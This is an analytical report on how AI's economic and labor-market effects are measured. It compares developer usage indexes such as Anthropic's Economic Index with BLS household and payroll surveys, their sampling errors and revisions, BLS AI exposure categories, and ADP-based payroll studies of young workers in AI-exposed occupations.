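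Anthropic tested the new questions by comparing Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts. Staff had permission to read these transcripts because the users had submitted feedback. For API records, Anthropic used internal and synthetic data. It acknowledges that neither set fully represents real traffic. It is confident that the measures point in the right direction but advises against treating any of them as exact.

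### From weekly samples to continuous sampling

Anthropic's data repository lists the first two releases, and file names in a later copy give the date of the third release's sample. All six editions through June 2026 appear below.

| Published | Sample | Days from end of sample to publication | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2025 | January 2025 | Under 6 weeks | First task shares |
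| March 27, 2025 | March 2025 | Under 4 weeks | Update for a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| September 15, 2025 | August 4–11, 2025 | 35 | Business API use, countries and US states |
| January 15, 2026 | November 13–20, 2025 | 56 | The five primitives |
| March 24, 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | 40 | Users' experience and choice of model |
| June 26, 2026 | April and May 2026 | 26 | Continuous sampling, types of output, user survey |

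These lags are similar to those of the monthly and quarterly official statistics, although Anthropic has the data immediately. The gaps between samples made the total delay longer. A new use of Claude that began on August 12, 2025, just after one sample closed, could not appear in the data until the next sample began on November 13. Anthropic published that sample on January 15, 2026, which was 156 days after the use began.

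The split between automation and augmentation shows how hard it is to identify a trend from samples taken months apart. In January 2025, 41% of Claude.ai conversations were automated and 56% augmented. By August, automation was slightly ahead, at about 49% to 47%, and the share of directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39%. In November, automation fell back to 45% and augmentation rose to 52%. Anthropic concluded that the August spike had overstated the speed of the shift toward automation, although the long-term trend still seemed to be in that direction.

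The November reversal may not reflect a change in users' habits. By then Claude.ai had gained features, including persistent memory and file creation, that could encourage longer collaboration. Anthropic had also switched the classifying model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. It says such changes tend to have modest effects, but the shift was only four or five points. Classifying the same sample with both models would show how much of the shift came from the switch.

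In *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai conversations, down from 24% in November. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The average wage associated with the tasks fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. Anthropic had estimated after the November sample that US states would reach equal use per person in two to five years. With one more sample, it revised the estimate to five to nine years.

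Part of the change on Claude.ai came from programmers switching to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and whose traffic appears in the API sample. Since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the API data. Someone who followed only the Claude.ai data might have concluded that AI was doing less programming. Claude Code also splits a job into many small API calls, each with its own task label, so the unit of measurement changed too.

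For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with a continuous sample of conversations, large enough to show patterns by the hour. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on April 16. The logs can therefore show within a day that people's behavior has suddenly changed, although Anthropic published this example 73 days later.

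A new classifier also labels what each conversation produces. It found an output in 93% of conversations, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). This helps separate uses that a task label would combine. The median conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, while the median Claude Code session that does so has one human prompt. Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points higher on the five-point autonomy scale. About two-thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more of the same kinds of task, and the rest from a different mix of outputs.

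The June edition was also the first to include a survey of users. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of up to 20 sessions each, and left out anyone with fewer than five. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. That could be because delegation works well for them, or because enthusiasts delegate more. The link held after Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude.ai, but Anthropic can't rule out the second explanation.

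By mid-November 2026, no new edition had appeared on Anthropic's dashboard, and the latest figures in the Index were about five and a half months old. The company had published other usage research in the meantime, including a November 5 study of 207,049 sessions of research use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code. Studies like this add detail on one group of users but don't extend the regular series.

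### OpenAI's and Microsoft's studies

The closest counterpart from OpenAI is *How People Use ChatGPT*, published by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues in September 2025. They used a model to classify about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans, dated May 2024 to June 2025. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, while computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations on Claude.ai. The categories are not identical, but a gap that wide must come mostly from differences between the two companies' customers, so neither company's figures can represent AI use as a whole.

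Chatterji and colleagues also divided messages by intent. In 49% the user was asking for information or advice, in 40% the user wanted the model to produce something, and in 11% the user was doing neither. These categories resemble augmentation and automation but aren't interchangeable with them. For example, a user who works through ten drafts of a letter with the model is asking it to produce something, but Anthropic would count the conversation as augmentation.

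For *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analyzed 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations from January to September 2024. They recorded what the user was trying to do separately from what the AI did. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's activity is operating office equipment, while the AI's is closer to training the user. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap. A single task label per conversation therefore doesn't show whether the AI is doing a worker's task or teaching the worker how to do it.

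Microsoft also publishes estimates of how many people use AI in each country. Its analysts start from activity on Microsoft's systems and adjust for the company's share of devices, internet access and population. They estimated that 16.3% of people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. Unlike the Anthropic and OpenAI studies, these estimates cover more than one developer's customers, but they depend on the adjustments being right. They also don't measure how much each person uses AI.

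The companies' results sometimes agree where they can be compared. Anthropic found that coursework made up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries and personal use a larger share in richer ones. Microsoft found a similar pattern in its own data, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to one company's customers.

### A falling share can hide rapid growth

The number of conversations about a task is the total number of conversations multiplied by the task's share. A usage index normally gives only the share. Suppose a developer's customers use its model for bookkeeping, among other things:

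| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations that month | 100 million | 500 million |
| Share about bookkeeping | 20% | 12% |
| Bookkeeping conversations that month | 20 million | 60 million |
| Bookkeeping conversations in a sample of one million | 200,000 | 120,000 |

If total AI usage grows fivefold while its use for bookkeeping triples, bookkeeping's share in a published usage index falls by two-fifths. An economist who sees only the index might conclude that bookkeepers have become less exposed to AI.

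Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages related to work fell from 47% to 27%. But Chatterji and colleagues also published the total number of messages, which rose from 451 million a day to about 2.6 billion. Work messages therefore more than tripled, from 213 million a day to 716 million. Without the totals, ChatGPT would have seemed to be growing less important at work.

Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. If total conversations grew by more than 18% over those eight months, the number involving these tasks rose even though their share fell. The Index doesn't include the total, presumably because it would give competitors a good idea of the company's business.

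The Anthropic AI Usage Index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Denmark scored 2.1, so its share of use was about twice its population share. The index doesn't measure total use, so a tenfold rise in every country would leave every score unchanged.

Some of the primitives are not shares, so they could in principle show a takeoff even without totals. If agents began to complete week-long projects, the average time a person would need for a task should rise. But these averages also depend on who is using the product. Anthropic found that the estimated time fell by about two minutes between November 2025 and February 2026 and that prompts became slightly simpler, even though Claude improved over the same period with two new versions of Opus, its strongest model class. New users asking about sports and the weather pulled the average down. Separate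 figures for long-standing users, or for the most demanding tenth of tasks, would be less affected by changes in who uses the product.

### The model's own estimates

According to the November 2025 estimates, a typical Claude.ai task would take 3.1 hours without AI and 15 minutes with it, a speedup of about 12 times. That is much too large to treat as a productivity gain. Claude produced both time estimates, and it classified a third of the conversations as failures. Users might never have done some of the tasks without AI, and the conversations don't include the time users later spend checking or correcting the results. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no productivity gain.

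Anthropic has some outside evidence for the estimates. Claude's time estimates correlate with how long software tasks actually take, and its education estimates correlate with the schooling of workers in the matching occupations. These correlations support using the estimates to rank tasks, but estimates that were all double the true values would still correlate perfectly with them.

Success is even harder to judge from a transcript. A legal memo can look finished but cite an invented case, which the user may not discover until a week later. Claude judges each API record from a single prompt and response, which may partly explain why its measured success rate is lower there than in conversations. Anthropic suggests another reason, that people in a conversation can correct Claude as they go.

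The user survey avoids some of these problems by asking people directly, and 86% of respondents said AI had made them faster. But Anthropic states that the respondents don't represent the general population. About 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

### Voluntary publication and the case for it

Anthropic argues for publishing usage data on the grounds that AI will probably have its earliest effects where it already does the most work, so the data could give researchers and governments time to prepare. It calls the primitives a leading indicator of AI's economic effects. That is plausible, since a business has to use a model before the model can affect its payroll. But confirming it would require finding changes in usage that reliably came before changes in jobs or output, which Anthropic accepts would be the strongest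 test. Outside economists have begun to use the automation shares to study employment among young workers. When the September 2025 edition came out, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory told Fortune (2025) that the edition's purpose was not to draw conclusions about future effects on the labor market.

The developers decide what to publish and when. They also have a stake in the results, as Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) pointed out, because a technology that looks revolutionary attracts customers and investors. Selective publication is a more realistic concern than distortion. A company could publish the measures that interest it and leave out others, and readers would have no way to tell. Nothing in the Index suggests that Anthropic has distorted the figures, and some of its findings, such as the fall in average task value, do little to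 promote the company.

In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that data on real AI use are concentrated in a handful of companies, and that their published analyses often answer the companies' own questions. In a pilot earlier that year, it let three outside research groups design their own studies. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed the aggregate results. This gives outside researchers some say over the questions, but they still depend on Anthropic to run the queries.

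### The developers' own staff and research

The Anthropic Economic Index and the OpenAI and Microsoft studies have no separate series for the companies' own staff or research. The regular data therefore exclude *internal deployment*, an AI company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic has instead published occasional studies. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and examined internal data from Claude Code.

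A broader study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 16, 2026), found that by August the AI agents that employees direct were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organization the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). These ratios understate the total work done by agents because they leave out those that run fully on their own (华尔街见闻, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, in Chinese).

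Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the combined hours of both kinds of agents first exceeded human hours in March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), relying on a Guardian account, gives May. If March is right, agent hours per human hour grew roughly sixfold or more in five months, while the company's workforce was also growing fast. The study became public about seven months after the crossover, which no edition of the Index would have shown.

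An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of human work, and agents can be slow or repeat themselves. But output also rose, with engineers making about five times as many code commits (saved changes to a program) per person as in December 2025. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters later added much more code. They caution that adoption wasn't random, so the engineers with the most to gain may have started first. Outside researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, with Anthropic expected to list on the stock market soon.

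Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven research and development accounted for about 12% of the computing power it used for AI research and development on July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic released the estimate 59 days after that week ended. One week can't show a trend, and as with the Index, a percentage doesn't show whether the total is growing. Agent hours, commits and shares of computing power also don't measure how much faster the research is going, which an intelligence explosion would change first.

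## Government labor statistics

Developers' logs show what people ask AI to do, but not whether anyone loses a job or earns less as a result. In the United States, the first official evidence on jobs is BLS's monthly report, which comes out about three weeks after the week it describes and is based on surveys whose regular questions don't mention AI.

The BLS jobs report of December 4, 2026, was hard to interpret. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) notes that economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Some analysts were alarmed, but another called the report "awesomely strong," arguing that few idle people were left to hire. BLS described employment as "essentially unchanged" (Newsroom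 America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026), which was statistically the safest reading.

### Six sources, from fastest to slowest

The jobs report combines two surveys, one of households and one of employers. Four slower sources add detail.

| Source | Who reports | What it counts | Time to publication | Later revisions | Occupation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
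| Current Population Survey (CPS) | Households | People with jobs, seeking jobs or doing neither | About 3 weeks after the reference week | Seasonal adjustments, once a year | Yes |
| Current Employment Statistics, or payroll survey | Employers | Jobs, hours and hourly pay by industry | About 3 weeks after the 12th of the month | Twice in the next two months, then yearly | No |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | Employers | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs | About 5 weeks after the month ends | The next month, then yearly | No |
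| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | Employers, through unemployment insurance filings | Nearly all payroll jobs, by industry and county | About 5 months after the quarter ends | In later quarterly releases | No |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Employers' wage records, linked to data on workers | Hires, departures and earnings by industry, age and sex | 4 to 6 months | Every quarter | No |
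| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | Employers | Jobs and wages by detailed occupation | About a year | Not routinely | Yes |

Of the six sources, only the Current Population Survey (CPS) and Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) record occupation, the information researchers most need to look for AI's effects. The CPS comes out quickly but has a small sample, while OEWS is more detailed but slower to appear. Weekly unemployment insurance claims come out faster than any of the six, but in some years most unemployed people did not apply for benefits, according to *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a review of federal data by the think tank Equitable Growth.

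### What the household survey can detect

Census Bureau interviewers conduct the Current Population Survey (CPS) for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in person or by telephone. They ask about one week, generally the one that contains the 12th of the month. Under the definitions in BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026), anyone who did any paid work that week counts as employed. To count as unemployed, a person must have had no work, been available for it and looked for it in the last four weeks, though people who expect to be recalled from a layoff need not have looked.

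These definitions miss some of the ways AI could affect work. A freelance translator whose paid hours fall from 40 a week to three still counts as employed, and one who loses all her clients and stops looking for more counts as outside the labor force. The single reference week adds to the delay. Someone who worked on Monday, October 12, 2026, and lost their job the next day counted as employed in October. The loss could appear in the November figures at the earliest, and those were published 52 days after it happened.

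The CPS has also become less precise, according to the *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey*, which BLS gave Congress in April 2026. The sample is 60,000 eligible households, the same as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61%. Over the last 15 years, the response rate has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 two decades ago. A net change of fewer than 50 answers could move the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

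Confirming a change of 0.18 percentage points in the unemployment rate now takes two months of data, up from one month twenty years ago. In today's labor force, a change of that size is about 300,000 people.

About 276 million civilians aged 16 and over live outside institutions such as prisons. If each respondent represents 3,500 of them, the survey has roughly 79,000 respondents. Twenty years ago there were about 229 million such civilians and each respondent represented 2,100, which gives roughly 109,000 respondents. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents, so it has grown by about 17%, and the smallest detectable monthly change has risen from 0.18 percentage points to about 0.21. Averaging two months would lower it to 0.15 if the two samples were independent, but many of the same households answer in both months, so the gain is smaller.

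If AI put 100,000 more people out of work every month and nothing else changed, unemployment would rise by about 0.06 points a month. Confirming the rise would take at least four months, and the report would still not indicate that AI was the cause.

### The error for five million young workers

The limits are much tighter for particular groups. Young workers in jobs that AI could do are an obvious group to watch, and a rough estimate for 5 million of them needs three assumptions:

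- Each respondent stands for 3,500 people, which gives about 1,430 respondents.
- Clustering and weighting make the variance 1.5 times that of a simple random sample of the same size.
- Estimates for consecutive months have a correlation of 0.5, because most of the households are the same.

The standard error of the group's employment is then 3,500 × √(1,430 × 1.5), or about 162,000 workers (3.2% of the group). The table shows how large a change must be to be statistically significant at 90% confidence.

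| Comparison | Smallest significant change | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| One month with the next | 5.3% | 265,000 |
| Two months far enough apart to have independent samples | 7.5% | 375,000 |
| Two 12-month averages, each as informative as four independent months | 3.8% | 190,000 |

If 200,000 of these workers, or one in 25, lost their jobs in a single month, the next CPS would probably not show a statistically significant fall in their employment. A comparison of yearly averages could, but only after employment had been lower for a full year. The group's monthly unemployment rate would be just as uncertain, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way if the rate was 8%.

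Monthly changes would be harder to detect if the correlation were closer to zero than assumed. The calculation also leaves out errors unrelated to sample size, such as people describing their jobs differently from one interview to the next. Payroll companies such as ADP have records on many more young workers, which is one reason researchers have turned to private data.

### The payroll survey and its revisions

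The payroll survey measures total employment far more precisely than the household survey. A monthly change of about 122,000 jobs is statistically significant in the payroll survey, compared with about 650,000 in the household survey. BLS surveys about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, whose 622,000 worksites account for roughly 26% of payroll jobs. The survey counts everyone who received pay for any part of the pay period that includes the 12th. It counts a person with two jobs twice and excludes most self-employed people, so it would generally miss a freelancer displaced by AI.

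Many employers reply late. In 2024, responses covered about 60% of the sample at the first release and about 90% by the third, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. BLS therefore revises each month's estimate twice, adding late replies and recalculating the seasonal adjustment. These revisions can be large. For September 2026, BLS first reported a gain of 29,000 jobs, then 60,000. The third figure, published on December 4, was 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

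After the monthly revisions, BLS makes a *benchmark revision* each February, replacing its estimate for the previous March with a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance records. It also adjusts the 11 months before that March and the nine after it. A single month can therefore have five or more published values. The estimates of new jobs for July 2023 were 187,000, 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and 148,000, and the last came 18 months after the first.

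The latest benchmark in the published series, for March 2025, lowered the level of employment by nearly 900,000 jobs, or about half a percent. That is small for a survey of this kind, but it averages about 75,000 jobs a month over a year. In October 2026, BLS put average job growth over the previous 12 months at 48,000 a month, so an error of the same size could make a shrinking job market look like a growing one.

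BLS adds new businesses to its sample only twice a year, so it forecasts the net effect of openings and closures on employment with a model built on past records. If AI allowed new companies to start with far fewer employees, or caused an unusual number of small firms to close, these forecasts could be wrong for many months before the benchmark corrected them.

### Turnover and administrative records

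An employer can shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Total employment would then fall slowly, and the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) would show why, since it counts hires, quits and layoffs separately. But JOLTS samples only about 16,000 establishments and provides no detail by occupation, so it can't show whether a fall in hiring at banks involves tellers, programmers or both.

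The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages comes from the reports employers file for unemployment insurance. It covers about 97% of employment, so sampling is hardly a problem, and BLS uses it as a benchmark for this reason. Its weaknesses are a five-month delay and a lack of information about what people do at work.

The Census Bureau uses related wage records for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. It links workers to employers through Social Security numbers, so researchers with access to the underlying files can follow someone from a lost job through unemployment to the next job. The published tables could show fewer people in their early twenties starting jobs at software companies, but not whether those people would have been programmers or receptionists. Some states now collect job titles and hours in their wage records, which would help, but Equitable Growth notes that the Bureau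 hasn't linked any of these records to its own surveys of AI use. Analysts therefore can't compare employment at firms that do and don't report using AI, even though the Bureau has both sets of data.

OEWS has occupational detail that the other employer sources lack. BLS published the figures for 2025 in May 2026. According to the economist Levanon, they show clerical and sales jobs falling sharply while much professional and managerial work grew faster. BLS builds each year's estimates from six half-yearly panels collected over three years, so sudden changes enter the series gradually. This makes OEWS useful for studying long-run shifts between occupations but poorly suited to tracking a takeoff that lasts 17 months.

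### A missing month and an agency under strain

During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, interviewers did not carry out the October household survey. The country had no monthly unemployment rate for the first time in nearly eight decades, according to RealPage's *Volatility Continues in the U.S. Labor Market*. BLS never filled the gap, because asking people in late November whether they had looked for work during one particular week in October would have produced unreliable answers. The October 2025 column in its household data tables is still blank.

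Employers keep payroll records, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics could collect October 2025 job figures retroactively. It published them with November's in *The Employment Situation* (2025) on December 16, 2025. The current estimate for October is a loss of 140,000 jobs. Researchers have no household data for that month to check whose jobs those were, and any 12-month average of household data that includes it covers only 11 months.

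On August 1, 2025, President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the agency cut its job estimates for the previous two months by a total of 258,000. Trump alleged, without evidence, that the figures were rigged. Revisions are a normal result of late survey replies, but if officials fear being punished for revisions, users have a new reason to doubt the data.

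The Departments of Commerce and Labor also eliminated three advisory committees in 2025, and GAO found that BLS had no plan to replace their regular feedback. GAO's overall assessment was fairly favorable. The 14 experts and users it interviewed generally thought the jobs report met users' needs, and BLS met its targets for precision and revisions from 2020 to 2025, though it relaxed one target during the pandemic. Agency studies found that falling response rates had limited effects on the accuracy of the household survey. BLS has not released its equivalent studies of the payroll survey because it had difficulty linking the survey to fuller records.

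Funding is the more persistent problem. BLS and the Census Bureau want to add an online version of the CPS, which would cost about $60 million a year, including a parallel survey to test it, but officials told GAO that limited funding could delay it. Meanwhile, a congressional directive attached to the 2026 budget called on BLS to track AI's effects, including "job loss, creation, and displacement," according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026).

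### Adding AI to surveys that don't ask about it

Until those questions exist, researchers combine the survey data with outside estimates of how exposed each occupation is to AI. They take a list of each occupation's tasks, usually from O*NET, and score how far AI could perform or assist each one. They combine the task scores into one score per occupation and assign it to everyone in the CPS with that occupation. They then compare employment, unemployment or pay between more and less exposed workers, before and after AI tools became common. The think tank EIG (2025), for example, sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, with dancers and construction helpers toward the less exposed end.

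One reason for the grouping is that samples are small. The CPS has nearly 500 occupation categories, so the average occupation has fewer than 100 employed respondents in a month. Pew Research Center combined all 12 monthly files for 2022 to get usable estimates. Even with five groups of equal employment, the gap in unemployment rates between the top and bottom fifths would have to be about 0.6 percentage points to be statistically significant in a single month. This estimate uses the same assumptions as before and an unemployment rate near 4%.

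Waiting for more data can reduce sampling error, but it won't resolve doubts about the exposure scores. Levanon compared two widely used exposure indexes with actual employment changes in OEWS. If the scores measured the near-term risk of losing a job to AI, employment should have grown more slowly in occupations with higher scores. Instead, one index was positively correlated with employment growth (+0.28) and the other was almost uncorrelated (+0.05). Levanon concludes that the indexes are faulty. However, they could still measure exposure well if AI has so far raised demand for many of the exposed workers, or if other forces have hidden its effect.

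Those other forces are a problem for every study of this type. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that exposed occupations may also differ from others in pandemic overhiring, ease of remote work, dependence on immigrant workers, and harm from tariffs. Results also change with the choice of exposure measure, so a fall in exposed jobs that appears under one measure but not another is weak evidence.

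### The BLS exposure categories

On August 27, 2026, BLS introduced its own AI exposure categories, which at least give researchers a common starting point. It combined five existing sources. Three compare AI's capabilities with the tasks or abilities that occupations require, and two use observed activity, one from Anthropic's Claude and one from Microsoft Copilot. BLS then rated each occupation's exposure as low, moderate, high or very high. The very high category contains 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives, according to TechInformed.

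The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) acknowledges several limits. The categories don't separate automation from augmentation, and they don't predict adoption or job losses. The three theoretical sources assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, before AI agents could do long pieces of work on their own. Most of the sources leave out image and video generation. All five treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, so they ignore cases in which one task that AI can't do holds up the rest.

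The categories are also relative. "Very high" means high compared with other occupations, so the categories might not change if AI became much better at every job at once. They are useful for deciding where to look for AI's effects, but they can't show that AI has become more capable.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published AI exposure categories for occupations alongside its 2025–2035 job projections. Exposure and expected job losses are only loosely connected. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top exposure category, but BLS projects that employment will fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4% for web developers. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) projects 3.5% growth in total employment over the decade.

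The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the projection method assumes productivity and technology will advance in line with the past, with cautious adjustments where the evidence is convincing. A figure projected this way is therefore not evidence against a takeoff, and BLS acknowledges that recent developments in AI have raised the prospect of faster progress.

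### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, uses CPS data in a way that needs no exposure score. It measures how far the mix of occupations has moved from a starting date, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compares the pace with earlier periods of technological change. The measure is a dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × Σ |sᵢ(now) − sᵢ(start)|

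Here sᵢ is occupation i's share of all workers. In an economy with three occupations, if clerks go from 20% of workers to 17%, programmers from 10% to 11% and carers from 70% to 72%, the absolute changes add up to six points and D is half that, 3%. That is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

In its first results, published in October 2025, the Budget Lab found that the occupational mix had changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early years of the internet, by about one percentage point. Some of the change had begun before the release. The Budget Lab concluded that AI had not yet caused a discernible disruption across the labor market.

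That is good evidence against a large reshuffling of occupations by late 2025, but the index misses some changes. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, all the shares would stay the same and D would be zero. The index would also miss a programmer who now spends the day supervising AI agents, because the job title hasn't changed.

Sampling noise, by contrast, raises the index. Random errors make some shares too high and others too low, and they add up instead of canceling out because the formula ignores the sign of each change. With about 47,000 employed respondents and 500 occupations of equal size, comparing two single months would give a D of nearly 6% even if nothing had changed. Real occupations vary in size, which lowers the figure, and pooling months lowers it further. But the CPS has fewer respondents than it did in the 1990s, so noise now raises the index more, which could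 explain part of a one-point difference between the two periods.

### AI in the time-use survey

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) has also proposed adding a set of AI questions to the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe how they spent the previous day. It invited comments on the questions in a notice of July 10, 2026, and the comment period closed on September 8.

The survey draws its respondents from households that have finished the CPS, so BLS already has information on their work and families. Depending on the final questions, it could show which occupations use AI, and perhaps for how long, at home as well as at work. That would come closer to measuring intensity of use than the yes-or-no answers in the Census Bureau's regular business survey do. But BLS normally publishes time-use results once a year, about six months after the year ends, and the sample is much smaller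 than that of the CPS. The questions would therefore be better suited to describing how people use AI in their daily lives than to detecting a sudden change.

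## Private payroll and hiring data

The government's household survey has too few respondents to follow young workers in particular occupations closely. ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, has records on hundreds of thousands of young workers. Economists at Stanford used these records to study those in jobs exposed to AI and found an employment gap that has widened since late 2022. Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the gap and how much ADP's clients resemble other employers.

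### How payroll records become an index

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people, about one in six US workers. Its records include each person's employer, base pay, year of birth and, usually, job title. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP's research arm turn part of these records into a monthly index called the Canaries Dashboard.

The Lab starts by holding the set of firms constant. ADP gains and loses clients all the time, and a new client with 10,000 employees would otherwise look like 10,000 new jobs. The dashboard therefore includes only firms with five years of continuous history at ADP. It covered 25,000 firms at its launch in June 2026. In November 2022, those firms employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations, about 340,000 of them aged 22 to 25.

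ADP's researchers assign each job title to a standard occupation, also using the job description, industry and location. There are more than 7,000 standardized titles, including "search engine optimization specialist." *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzes a sample in which about 30% of workers have no title. The economists assigned these workers their most recent known occupation or, if there was none, their next known one. Without this step, the main result still appears, but the decline is slightly smaller.

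The Lab then ranks more than 730 occupations by AI exposure and divides them into five groups. Each group has the same number of occupations but not of workers. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth accounted for 38.3% of employment in the sample and the least exposed for 6.4%. Finally, the Lab splits the workers by age and calculates an index for each combination of age and exposure:

Index = workers in the group this month ÷ workers in the group in November 2022

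The base month is when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a group had 50,000 workers then and has 45,000 now, its index is 0.90.

The five-year window moves forward every month, so the set of firms changes slightly and past values can change with it. The rule also excludes young companies. A firm founded in 2023 that joined ADP immediately can't enter the index until 2028, so the dashboard would miss any jobs that AI start-ups create or make unnecessary in the meantime.

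Fixing the set of firms also biases the panel toward those that survive. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in the study's panel grew by 6.3%, compared with 2.8% for private employment in the official payroll survey. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave, employment in the ADP records fell by 3.7%. The index is therefore much better for comparing groups of workers within the panel than for measuring national employment.

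### What the Canaries study found

In August 2025, the first version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 13% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. With two more months of data, the estimated decline was 16%. Both estimates came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual employers.

The August 2026 update uses a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so their employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs were lost.

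The three published headline figures are 13%, 16% and 19%, but the last uses a different method and can't be compared directly with the first two. By the new measure, the gap took 32 months to reach 15%, in July 2025, and another 11 months to reach 19%. It grew by about 5.6 points a year in the first period and 4.4 in the second, so it is still widening, but there is no sign that it is widening faster.

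Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample, even a large change in their employment hardly affects the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there has been no widespread displacement.

The gap comes from hiring. The economists counted a hire when a worker first appeared at a firm and a separation when one disappeared, and totaled each over 12 months. Since 2022, separation rates for young workers have fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, but hiring rates have diverged. Firms are apparently hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing the ones they have, so a count of layoffs would miss most of the change.

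Base pay has changed little by comparison. But the records exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that are also most exposed to AI.

### Automation and augmentation

To see whether the way people use AI matters for employment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the payroll data with the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude as automation or augmentation. They then related each occupation's change in employment to its measures of automation, augmentation and total Claude use simultaneously.

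For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation. The difference was 3.6 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for the oldest workers. Augmentation had no significant association with young workers' employment and a small positive association with that of workers over 40. The results were similar with later editions of Anthropic's data.

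Every month, the dashboard shows that employment among the youngest workers is falling or growing more slowly in occupations with a higher share of automation. It shows no clear relationship between these workers' employment and the share of augmentation.

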